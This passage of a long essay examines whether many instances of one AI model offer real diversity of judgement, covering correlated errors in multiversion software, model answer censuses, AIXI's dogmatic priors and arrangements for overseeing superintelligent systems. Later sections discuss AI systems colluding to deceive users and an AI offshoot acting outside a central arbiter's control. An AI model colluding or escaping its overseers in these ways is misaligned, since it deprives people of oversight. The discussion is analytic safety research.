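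Some models also gave unusual answers. Thirty-two per cent of the answers from Microsoft's Phi-4 were unique to it, and 15 of a sample of 22 of these were valid, such as the mineral pectolite. When asked for a cheese, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 named gouda in all eight attempts, while most models chose cheddar. Nobody knows whether models that give unusual answers to such questions would also suggest unusual causes of a disease.

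Reasoning had the opposite effect here from the one Bao and colleagues reported. Of the 25 models that let users switch reasoning off, 22 gave more conventional answers when it was on. The tasks may explain the difference. When every answer is equally good, as with trees, reasoning may lead a model to the safest one, whereas a scientific puzzle gives it something to work out. No one has tested both tasks on the same models.

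### A crowd of models and a crowd of scholars

*Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models with 73 scholars (13 professors and 60 doctoral students). The task was to judge which of 13 facts about an academic paper, such as the estimated share of female authors or whether it appeared in a social science journal, best predict that it discusses racial inequality, and which best predict that it discusses gender inequality.

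Each participant chose five facts and said whether each one made the topic more or less likely. The correct answers came from a statistical analysis of tens of thousands of papers. A correct fact with the right direction added 0.2 to the score, one with the wrong direction subtracted 0.2, and random guessing would earn 0 on average. Participants also chose the three pairs of facts, out of 78 possible pairs, whose combination they thought mattered most, and these were scored similarly. The researchers scored a crowd by averaging its members' predictions and marking the average.

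| Task | Average person | Average model | 73 people combined | 25 models combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single facts | 0.411 | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.475 |
| Gender, single facts | 0.578 | 0.624 | 0.731 | 0.693 |
| Race, pairs of facts | 0.128 | 0.400 | 0.348 | 0.528 |
| Gender, pairs of facts | −0.005 | −0.013 | −0.009 | −0.017 |

The first row is the clearest evidence for human diversity. The average person and the average model were equally good, but combining people's predictions raised the score by 0.17, compared with 0.06 for the models. People kept their advantage on single facts when the researchers compared crowds of equal size, from two to 25 members. Across the four tasks, people's predictions differed from one another 86 per cent more than the models' did.

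The human crowd's advantage was not general, however. On gender and single facts, its lead could be due to chance. On race and pairs of facts, people gained more from combining than the models did, but they started so far behind that the models' crowd still scored higher, though not significantly. On gender and pairs, everyone was guessing, so averaging did not help. Only the first of the four crowd comparisons was statistically significant (p = 0.023), which is modest evidence given that four were made.

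Participants also explained their predictions in writing. A clustering program placed between 92 and 100 per cent of the models' explanations in a single dense group, compared with 10 to 32 per cent of the people's. After seeing the correct results, the models changed their explanations 42 per cent more than the people did, on the researchers' measure, but the models' explanations stayed as tightly grouped as before. The people's explanations moved about 12 per cent closer together but remained much more varied than the models'.

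People and models shared some blind spots. The share of female authors was among the best predictors that a paper discusses race, but only 18 of the 98 participants, human and AI, identified it. The share of Asian authors also ranked near the top as a predictor of papers on gender, but only six participants chose it. Both groups assumed that race predicts writing about race and gender predicts writing about gender. A panel that mixed people with models from every developer would probably have made the same mistake.

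Li and colleagues describe their project as a single case study. It covers one subject, and the correct answers are correlations, so a good theory might disagree with them. They also recruited doctoral students from any specialism, which may have made the human group more varied than researchers in an ordinary field. Blinded raters scored the models' theories higher than the people's, partly, it seems, because the models' theories were more elaborate, but more elaborate theories did not predict better. A research director who judged each theory by how well it read would have preferred the models, which were the less diverse group.

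### Programs written by separate teams

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. To make a critical program safer, an organisation can have several teams write it separately from one specification, run all the versions, and use the majority output. The method works best if the teams' programs fail on different inputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test inputs.

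Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 0.07 per cent of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Some of these joint failures involved programs from both universities. In a later analysis with Susan Brilliant, Knight and Leveson found that some programmers had made the same logical mistake, while others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs.

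Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained in 1985 why this should happen even if the teams never communicate. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen team's program fails on input x. Two teams working separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the rate of joint failure if failures were independent. The second is the variance in difficulty, which is never negative. So unless every input is equally hard, programs from separate teams fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

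Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller, in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (1989), asked what happens if the teams have to use different methods, A and B, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The chance that both fail becomes

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for method A are easy for method B, the two programs fail together less often than independent programs would.

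Suppose, to use invented numbers, that half the questions about a disease concern infections and half concern poisons. Models trained by method A get 2 per cent of the infection questions and 18 per cent of the poison questions wrong, and models trained by method B have the reverse error rates. Every model is wrong on 10 per cent of questions overall, so two models with independent errors would both be wrong on 1 per cent. Two models trained by method A are both wrong on 1.64 per cent, while a model trained by A and one trained by B are both wrong on 0.36 per cent.

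The result supports separate developers less than it first appears to, because the benefit comes from combining methods with opposite weaknesses, and rival companies have no particular reason to choose such methods. One designer who controlled both projects could choose them on purpose, if she knew where each method was weak. Companies that copy each other's successful methods move towards Eckhardt and Lee's case. Kim and colleagues found agreement among accurate models, which suggests that the industry has moved that way.

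### Why rival models come out alike

The most obvious cause is shared training text, and Parikh found its influence in models that had not yet had any post-training. He used open models whose developers publish the weights from each stage of training, and looked at how each model, before post-training, ranked the answers most popular among the 105 models. Each ranked the overall favourite first in 56 to 68 per cent of the categories, compared with 17 per cent expected by chance. Simple word frequency doesn't explain this, because the favourite was the most frequent word among the answers in only 14 of the 96 categories. For example, potato is a more common word than carrot, but it made up only 4 of the 828 vegetable answers.

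Models trained on the same text also share its gaps. In 1982, Daniel Shechtman observed a diffraction pattern with a fivefold symmetry that crystallographers considered impossible. Bisht and colleagues argue that a model trained on the literature of the time would probably have dismissed the observation, as many of Shechtman's colleagues did. If ten companies had each trained a model on that literature, every model would have had the same reason to dismiss it.

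Developers also imitate one another's methods, read the same papers and compete on the same leaderboards. Post-training then turns a mild preference into a strong one. In a 32-billion-weight version of Olmo 3, the share of answers that matched the overall favourite rose from 23 to 54 per cent during the stage where the model imitates example answers, and later stages changed it little. Part of the rise reflects the model learning to answer requests at all. Bisht and colleagues attribute the similarity between models mainly to preference training, but they compared only finished models and so couldn't show when it arose. Parikh's results suggest that most of it, at least for one-word answers, arises before preference training begins.

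Models can also learn from one another's output. When models were asked simply to pick a word, 46 per cent of the answers in the census were "serendipity". The starting Olmo model never gave that answer in 199 attempts, but after the imitation stage the model gave it in 27 of 198. The word occurs in only 395 of the 2.15 million examples used in that stage. Some of those examples are artificial records of a random-word tool, which returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. This evidence is only suggestive, but it shows how a quirk could spread through artificial training data without any developer choosing it.

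A company can also deliberately train a smaller model on a larger one's answers (distillation). Bisht and colleagues warn that the student may inherit the teacher's narrowness, along with biases that nobody can see in the training examples. They cite experiments in which a model passed on a trait through lists of numbers. This worked only when teacher and student started from the same or closely matched weights, so hidden transfer mainly affects related models within one company. Ordinary distillation doesn't require matched weights, because any model can copy another's visible answers and the order in which it considers possibilities. If more and more of the writing on the internet comes from models, every developer that trains on it will be doing some distillation, even unintentionally.

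None of this determines how alike models have to be. According to its developer's documentation, DeepSeek V3.2 was made by further training the same starting model as an earlier release, V3-0324. In the census, the earlier release was fairly conventional, while V3.2 was the third most unusual of the 105 models. Their most frequent answers differed in 40 of the 96 categories. Some of that gap came from V3.2 sampling more widely, and it narrowed when Parikh asked for the least random answers. But one company's decisions after the first stage of training were enough to create the gap.

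### What separate developers still add

Of the things separate developers can contribute, private data most directly addresses a shared blind spot. If every public source omits failed experiments, a company with its own laboratory can train on its own failures. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which Paul Raccuglia and others trained a machine-learning model on unpublished failed attempts to make certain crystals. Its predictions of which conditions would work beat those of experienced chemists. In the disease example, one company might have a hospital's records of every negative blood test, including the unreliable ones that helped get the virus dismissed. Its model could learn that the test is faulty, which instances trained on published papers would be unlikely to discover, however many there were.

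This advantage is only as large as the difference in the developers' data. Two companies that buy the same archive gain nothing over each other, and a company that adds a small private collection to a vast public one may barely change its model's answers. Owners of valuable data also have reasons to keep the resulting model private, and if they do, everyone else benefits only from the results they publish.

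Developers can also have different goals. A drug company wants a cause it can treat, and a water utility wants to know whether its wells are safe, so they would run different experiments even if their models agreed on every probability. But AI companies' goals overlap heavily, since most of them sell general assistants to the same customers. AI tools may also draw users towards the same questions, because a tool that works best where data are plentiful will attract different companies to the same data. Bisht and colleagues report a study by Qianyue Hao and others of 41.3 million papers, in which scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics studied shrank by 4.6 per cent as AI use spread.

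Differences between the models are the least important reason to have separate arbiters. A second company has a different budget and different debts. Its funding committee may consult a model that agrees with the first company's model on nearly everything, and still approve a project the first company turned down, because the second company has spare laboratory time.

Separate developers can also carry on when others give up. Suppose a slow but sound project has a one-in-three chance of surviving five years at any one company. If four companies each start such a project and decide independently whether to continue, there is an 80 per cent chance that at least one project will survive. A single system could imitate this with four protected teams, as long as its arbiter didn't shut any of them down. Separate companies don't need this protection from each other because they can't shut down a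 rival's project.

That freedom protects bad projects as well as good ones. A company may continue with a hypothesis that everyone else has rightly abandoned, or with an experiment that others stopped because it was dangerous. The usual cost of pursuing an unpopular theory about a disease is wasted money, but an experiment that makes a pathogen more infectious could harm people outside the company, and the rivals who judged it too risky could not prevent it without a regulator.

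## Would a superintelligence escape these limits?

The experiments so far used models less capable than a superintelligence, and greater ability might fix some of their failures. For example, the small model that rarely shared its private evidence in debates might do so if it were more capable. Other limits are mathematical, so a thousand superintelligent instances whose errors correlate at 0.6 would still be equivalent to only 1.67 independent judges. Greater ability could make their errors rarer and perhaps less correlated, but averaging their answers still wouldn't remove the errors they share.

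### A reasoner that considers everything

A community pursues different hypotheses partly because each member considers only some of the possibilities, so a reasoner that considered all of them might not need a community. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described such a reasoner in theory. It gives some weight to every hypothesis that a computer program can express, with more for shorter programs, and shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predict the evidence best. In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended the idea to an agent, AIXI, which treats every computable environment as possible and takes the action with the highest expected reward across all of them. No computable hypothesis starts with zero weight, so AIXI would consider from the start that a bacterium might live in supposedly sterile tissue.

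The prior hardly matters when the task is only to predict. If a program generates a sequence of 0s and 1s, the number of wrong predictions the reasoner makes can't exceed a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest program that generates it, however long the sequence runs. The prior depends on the programming language used to measure that length, but changing the language changes the limit only by a constant. Two ideal predictors with different priors would both soon be right about nearly everything, so they would agree.

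Research also involves choosing what to test, and the prior can permanently affect that choice. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any computable rule of conduct, some prior makes AIXI follow the rule unless its expected future reward becomes very low, even though that prior gives every hypothesis some weight. This "dogmatic prior" puts most of its weight on the hypothesis that the world behaves normally while the agent obeys the rule, but never gives any reward again once the agent breaks it.

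Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the agent gives this hypothesis a probability of 99 per cent. While the agent obeys the rule, the hypothesis predicts exactly what an ordinary world would produce, so no observation can lower that probability. The expected reward for breaking the rule is at most 0.01, because there is only a 1 per cent chance that the world is ordinary. The agent will therefore break the rule only if it expects less than 0.01 from obeying. If the rule is never to culture the sterile tissue, this agent could correctly predict the result of every experiment it runs and never run the one that would reveal the bacterium.

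Leike and Hutter deliberately designed this prior to be harmful, and their proof gives no reason to think that ordinary training would produce one like it. But they also make a more general argument that doesn't depend on such a prior. AIXI generally doesn't learn the value of actions it avoids, so it explores too little and keeps its initial bias indefinitely. Zollman's scientists dropped the better method in much the same way.

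An agent can avoid this problem by sometimes acting on a hypothesis it thinks unlikely. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that an agent using Thompson sampling eventually does as well as possible, on average, in any environment on its list, provided the list is countable and the agent acts on each hypothesis it draws for a while before drawing again. Agents that always take the action with the highest expected reward generally don't achieve this. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also recommends adding this kind of exploration to AIXI. So even a reasoner that overlooks nothing has to divide its effort among hypotheses, but it can do this over time without a second mind.

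A guarantee that the agent will do "as well as possible" is weak, because it is relative to whatever situation the agent is already in. An agent that ruins the last tissue sample can still meet it by doing as well as anyone could without one. The same proof gives a stronger guarantee, that the agent's average loss shrinks towards zero, but only if the agent can recover from its mistakes, which it can't if an experiment releases a pathogen.

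### What a finite reasoner leaves out

Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can calculate its weights exactly. A real system must leave hypotheses out, and extra speed helps only a little. Suppose a hypothesis about the disease consists of 100 yes-or-no choices, such as whether an organism is present, whether heat kills it and whether it needs a second infection to do harm. There are about 10³⁰ combinations. A machine that tested a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years to test them all. A machine a million times faster could handle only 20 more choices in the same time.

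A superintelligence would not search like this. A good doctor considers a handful of causes without running through the rest, and a superintelligence might do the same while missing far fewer good ones. But the process that determines which hypotheses it constructs would come from its training, and every instance would share it.

Singer and Garzino Demo use a similar argument to reject the idea of a single superintelligent researcher. They argue that hard problems have many solutions that look promising but lead nowhere, and that no investigator can reliably identify these in advance. They expect that even advanced models will get stuck on them, but that "what traps one model might not trap another built or trained differently". They say this follows from the structure of the problems, not from anything special about people.

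They rely partly on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004), which gives conditions under which a varied group of problem solvers outperforms a group of the best individuals. The theorem assumes that no solver always finds the best solution, so it wouldn't apply to problems that a superintelligence solves every time. It also assumes that somebody in the available pool can improve on any solution short of the best. This rules out a blind spot shared by everyone, so the theorem can't be used to determine whether a particular collection of models has one.

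### Agreeing because they are right

Capable reasoners may also agree simply because they have found the truth. Measurements of shared error partly allow for this. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and found that more accurate models agreed more often on those questions. But as mistakes become rarer, it gets harder to benefit from an outsider who makes different ones.

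Suppose an outsider is right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the system. If the system is wrong on 300 of 1,000 questions, the outsider corrects 180 of its mistakes and wrongly contradicts 280 of its right answers. If the system is wrong on only ten, the outsider corrects six and wrongly contradicts 396. Someone would then have to check 66 false alarms for each real correction, compared with fewer than two before. The checking is worthwhile if it takes little effort, or if one of the six corrections reveals the cause of a disease that the system would never have found. If nobody can check, following the outsider would add far more errors than it removed.

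One experiment supports the view that narrow search can be enough for some research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents train small language models out of ten faults, such as deception and caving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing a forum and a leaderboard. A separate program scored the result after each half hour or so of training.

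Scores kept rising while the spread of methods stayed flat or declined slightly, and agents that tried a wider range of methods did no better. On all seven faults for which experienced researchers had proposed methods, the agents' best method beat the best human one. However, the researchers could not revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues then started 30 new runs from the human ideas, but these runs did no better than 30 where the agents chose their own directions.

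This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's April experiment, in which giving the copies different starting places reportedly mattered a great deal. The difference may lie in the task. Chen and colleagues chose faults that public benchmarks already measure, and every run began with a survey of published methods, so good ideas were already available and the agents quickly learned which ones worked. The paper's measure of spread is also limited, because it sorts proposals into families of known methods, which an agent running on the same model as the research agents drew up from the literature. A kind of method that nobody had published would have no family, so the experiment can't show what the agents lost by never thinking of one.

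### Finding its own blind spots

A superintelligence that knew it had blind spots could look for them, but it would need a measure that reveals them. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) followed an agent that repeatedly edited code to improve a machine-learning system. Between the 30th and 300th rounds, the entropy of the algorithms it tried fell from 1.76 to 1.18 nats, roughly equivalent to a drop from six equally common kinds to three. Over the same period, a measure of surface variety stayed between 0.66 and 0.68, so that measure alone would not have revealed the decline. The agent's descriptions of its edits also grew more like published machine-learning text, as one would expect if it were falling back on its prior.

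Two obvious remedies, sampling at a higher temperature and Reflexion, failed to restore the variety. In Reflexion, an agent writes notes on its own failures and reads them before trying again. Two other methods helped, so the narrowing could be corrected once researchers had a way to measure it. But someone first had to think to measure variety in algorithms rather than in surface features.

A superintelligence could test itself more thoroughly by training copies only on documents that predate a known discovery. For example, it might train a copy on documents written before 1980 and ask it what causes stomach ulcers. If such copies regularly missed discoveries that scientists made a few years later, the superintelligence could learn which kinds of idea its training methods suppress and roughly how often. It could then estimate when to stop assigning more instances to a problem. But the method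 only works for blind spots that somebody has since overcome, and these may be easier to overcome than the rest.

### Building different minds

The system could also train new minds with different data, architectures and goals. But in 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger gave several reasons to expect advanced AI systems to be similar. Training a system costs far more than running it, so an organisation that has one will run many copies before it trains another. Competitors will buy access or copy a method that worked, since a failed training run is expensive. And once AI systems help build their successors, those systems will tend to pass on their own properties.

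Hubinger was mainly concerned with whether the systems would share their developers' intended goals, not whether they would propose the same hypotheses. An early objection was that systems might share algorithms but be fine-tuned on different data. Hubinger answered that once a system is general enough, fine-tuning mostly determines which task it does and leaves the rest unchanged. He accepted that one organisation could produce many different systems, which is what a superintelligence seeking diversity would have to do.

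The cost of training may matter less to a superintelligence than to a company, if it has plenty of computing power or finds more efficient ways to train. But it would still risk passing its assumptions on to its successors. If it has always taken a tissue to be sterile, it may vary a hundred features of its successors without giving any of them data from laboratories that doubted this. Changing the training method while keeping the same data may add little diversity. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) reports that an answer identified in one model family before post-training could predict the answer a different family would settle on after separate post-training. The paper's explanation is that the task and the data select the favoured answer.

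The system also has to decide which successors to keep. If it grades them against its own answers, it will underrate any that are right where it is wrong, as the model judges with fixed answer keys did. It may then discard the ones it most needs. It could avoid this by scoring successors on how well they predict new experiments, whose results it doesn't control.

### Dice and experiments

A random draw doesn't depend on anybody's judgement either. But it has to be truly random, and models are poor at producing randomness. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* cites West and Potts (2025), who found that post-training makes models worse at tasks such as generating random numbers, because they give particular answers too often. Attaching a device that generates random numbers from physical noise easily fixes this.

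Random draws work well when there are few enough options. Suppose a laboratory can run 10,000 kinds of experiment, 20 of which would reveal the bacterium, and the system considers all 20 pointless. If it runs only the experiments it rates highly, it will never find the bacterium. If it sets aside 600 experiments a year to be chosen at random, it has a 70 per cent chance of running at least one of the 20 in the first year, even if no instance believes in the bacterium or has thought of it.

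Drawing at random from 10³⁰ combinations of yes-or-no choices would almost certainly find nothing useful. Adding randomness to a model's reasoning can fail for a similar reason. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compared ways of encouraging variety during training. Late in training, one method sharply increased the randomness of the model's word choices, but the share of problems the model solved within 32 attempts levelled off or fell. Most of the extra variety was wrong answers.

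A superintelligence would also have to interpret its experiments correctly. Ulcer researchers saw the bacteria and dismissed them, and a system that ran the right experiment by luck might likewise record the result as contamination. It could reduce this risk by writing down in advance what it would count as a surprise and storing the raw images for later instances to re-examine. If a colony grew in every patient and in no healthy person, it would struggle to keep calling that contamination. But it would probably interpret an ambiguous result according to its old assumption.

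### Independence and control

Suppose the system builds a successor with different data, and the successor becomes convinced that a bacterium causes the disease. The centre thinks this is absurd. If the centre can cut off the successor's laboratory time, it still decides what gets tested, however different the successor's mind is. If it can't, the successor is making decisions that the centre rejects, and it is unclear in what sense the two are still one system.

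Nick Bostrom's account of superintelligence (2014) allows for both arrangements. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, summarises three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but faster, and a quality superintelligence does intellectual work that people can't do in practice. *Collective superintelligence* quotes his definition of the third form, "a system composed of a large number of smaller intellects" whose overall performance in many very general fields far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. Adding members or organising them better improves such a collective, which is best at tasks that can be split into parts.

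Bostrom's definition doesn't require the members to obey anyone. In a passage quoted on organism.earth about whether the internet might "wake up", he contrasts a "loosely integrated collective superintelligence" with a "unified super-intellect". A successor that can defy the centre could belong to the loose kind but could hardly belong to the unified one. Calling the loose kind one superintelligence settles the question in name only, because its diversity would come from members who can refuse each other, as it does in a group of separate developers.

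Evans and colleagues seem to want both debate within an agent and checks from outside it. They describe conflict among an agent's copies as a resource, "flexibly instantiated and dissolved" as problems arise and are solved. But whatever decides that a problem is solved and the debate can end is a final arbiter. For government, they insist that no concentration of intelligence should regulate itself. They propose that AI systems with different values audit one another, as when a labour department's system checks a company's hiring algorithm. That check works because the two systems have different owners.

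They also suggest that an agent's identity matters less than its ability to fill a role, just as a courtroom works no matter who the judge and attorneys are. Fixed roles can make a trial orderly and give each side a hearing, but if the judge and both attorneys ran on the same weights, they could all overlook the same evidence.

The network scientist Petter Holme, who admires Evans's work, doubts the argument from human society. In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, he says groups produce collective stupidity as well as collective intelligence, and he takes the diminishing returns in academic science as a sign that collective intelligence doesn't really scale. Collective intelligence and collective stupidity might now be in balance, in which case societies of agents would reach the same limit as people. Holme doesn't claim to know this, and he would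 rather everyone, including himself, stopped arguing by analogy with human society.

His objection weakens some arguments for plurality more than others. Nemeth's findings about dissenters concern how people react to one another, and may not apply at all to instances of a superintelligence. Eckhardt and Lee's formula for coincident failures, however, applies to any programs whose authors find the same inputs hard.

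### Varied systems under one user

K. Eric Drexler would avoid the dilemma by not building a single agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued against picturing superintelligent-level AI as one rational, goal-directed mind. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, his later restatement, describes how people could organise AI systems for large tasks. Generative models compete to propose and criticise plans. People choose among the plans with advice from other competing systems, then specialised agents carry out the chosen plan while other systems monitor the work. According to Drexler, this arrangement can reach superintelligent-level ability even though neither the whole nor any part of it is "a superintelligent AI".

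Drexler's main aim is to prevent collusion, in which AI systems cooperate to deceive their users. He thinks collusion is easier when the systems are few, have similar histories and objectives, and can communicate freely. So he recommends using many systems with different histories and information, setting some against each other, and limiting communication between them. These measures also help make errors less correlated, but systems can make the same errors without colluding. For example, two critics that can't communicate can both approve a false claim because they trained on the same textbooks.

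Some critics doubt that the systems would stay separate. If the systems were much smarter than their users and each did better by cooperating, they might cooperate without communicating, by predicting what the others would do. Drexler replies that nobody has shown this to be inevitable, and that designers have many ways to make such cooperation risky for the systems. A system could presumably predict a copy of itself most easily, which is another reason to want systems that really differ.

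The final arbiter in Drexler's arrangement is a person, whose mistakes come from a different source than the models' do. That helps catch shared errors that a model arbiter would miss. But she may not understand a superintelligent proposal well enough to choose it, and if all her advisers call the bacterium absurd, she will probably agree. Singer and Garzino Demo go further and would have several decision makers. They worry that a risk-averse "manager" agent at the top of a hierarchy might suppress a wild hypothesis before anyone could develop it. In the ecosystem they prefer, separate groups pursue competing goals, publish to a shared database and check one another's results without seeing how the original group reached them.

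Singer and Garzino Demo don't count every system with several parts as a plurality. Many current models have a "mixture of experts" architecture, which sends different pieces of text to different parts of the network, called experts. Singer and Garzino Demo point out that these experts train together to reduce a single measure of error, so they share the same blind spots. On their view, a superintelligence with a million such experts would still be one inquirer.

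### Degrees of autonomy

Control comes in degrees, so a system might give its offshoots enough independence to be useful while remaining one system in other respects. A university can't dismiss a tenured professor for an unpopular theory, but it still decides who gets the next post. Similarly, the central system could keep control of safety and the total budget while leaving an offshoot free to choose its own hypotheses.

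Giving an offshoot partial freedom may not help at all if the centre would still block its idea at any one necessary step. To establish that a bacterium causes the disease, the offshoot has to propose the idea, get patients and equipment, keep going after early failures and have someone take its result seriously.

However, the offshoot needs this freedom only until it has evidence that the centre would accept. Suppose the centre gives the bacterium hypothesis a probability of one in 10,000, and growing the bacterium from a patient's tissue would be 100 times as likely if the hypothesis were true as if it were false. One such result raises the probability to about 1 per cent, and a second, independent one raises it to about even. The centre would then fund the project willingly. A three-year laboratory lease that the centre could not revoke might therefore give the offshoot enough independence.

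The dilemma mostly disappears for questions like this one, because the two minds disagree about what is likely but agree about what would count as evidence. It returns when they disagree about the evidence. If the centre is certain that anything grown from that tissue is contamination, it would consider each new culture equally likely whether the hypothesis is true or false, so even a hundred cultures would leave its estimate at one in 10,000. When the lease ran out, the offshoot would be convinced but the centre would not have changed its mind. Another party would then have to break the deadlock by extending the lease or trying an antibiotic on the patients.
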